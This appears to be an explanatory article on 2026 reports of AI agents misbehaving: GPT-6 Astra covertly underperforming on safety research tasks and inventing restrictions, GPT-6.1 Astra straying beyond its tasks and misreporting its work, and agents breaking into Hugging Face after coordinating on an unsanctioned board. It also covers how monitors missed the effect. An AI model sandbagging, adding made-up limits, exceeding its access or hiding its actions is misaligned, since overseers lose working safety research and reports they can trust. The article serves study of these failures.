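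The Chinese technology site behind IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports how the gap changed as OpenAI removed different runs:

| Runs removed | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those where Astra's written reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also those where it expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Monitors that looked for a stated decision to underperform would therefore have missed most of the effect. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results. OpenAI found one automatic grader that favoured covert underperformance in some tests, and a training dataset that made the model more likely to invent restrictions. It couldn't show that either caused the gap, and it found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research. The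 simplest explanation is excessive caution, since telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half.

thezvi writes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that groups including the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research had worried for some time that models might sabotage safety work. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it admitted in the system card that it would probably be unable to catch a model that covertly underperformed, and one of its own researchers said publicly that he was very worried Astra was doing this, as Transformer reported. But OpenAI had no measurement of the problem. The paired tasks were not hard to design, and running them on each new model during training would have revealed the gap even if no one understood its cause.

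Later that month OpenAI did catch a different problem before release. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model strayed outside its assigned tasks and was less honest about what it had done, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

Testing one agent at a time can miss what happens when many work together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

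Two studies from November 2026 measured group effects directly. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of agents could act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks, largely because each agent checked less and left problems to the others. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues simulated four settings with shared resources and found that the group did worse when every user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone.

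No theorem prevented anyone from predicting these effects, but developers cannot test every combination of team, task and way of communicating, so they need to know which features of a team matter. Srinivasan and colleagues found that it helped to name one agent as safety lead or to have a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, though they sound just as sensible.
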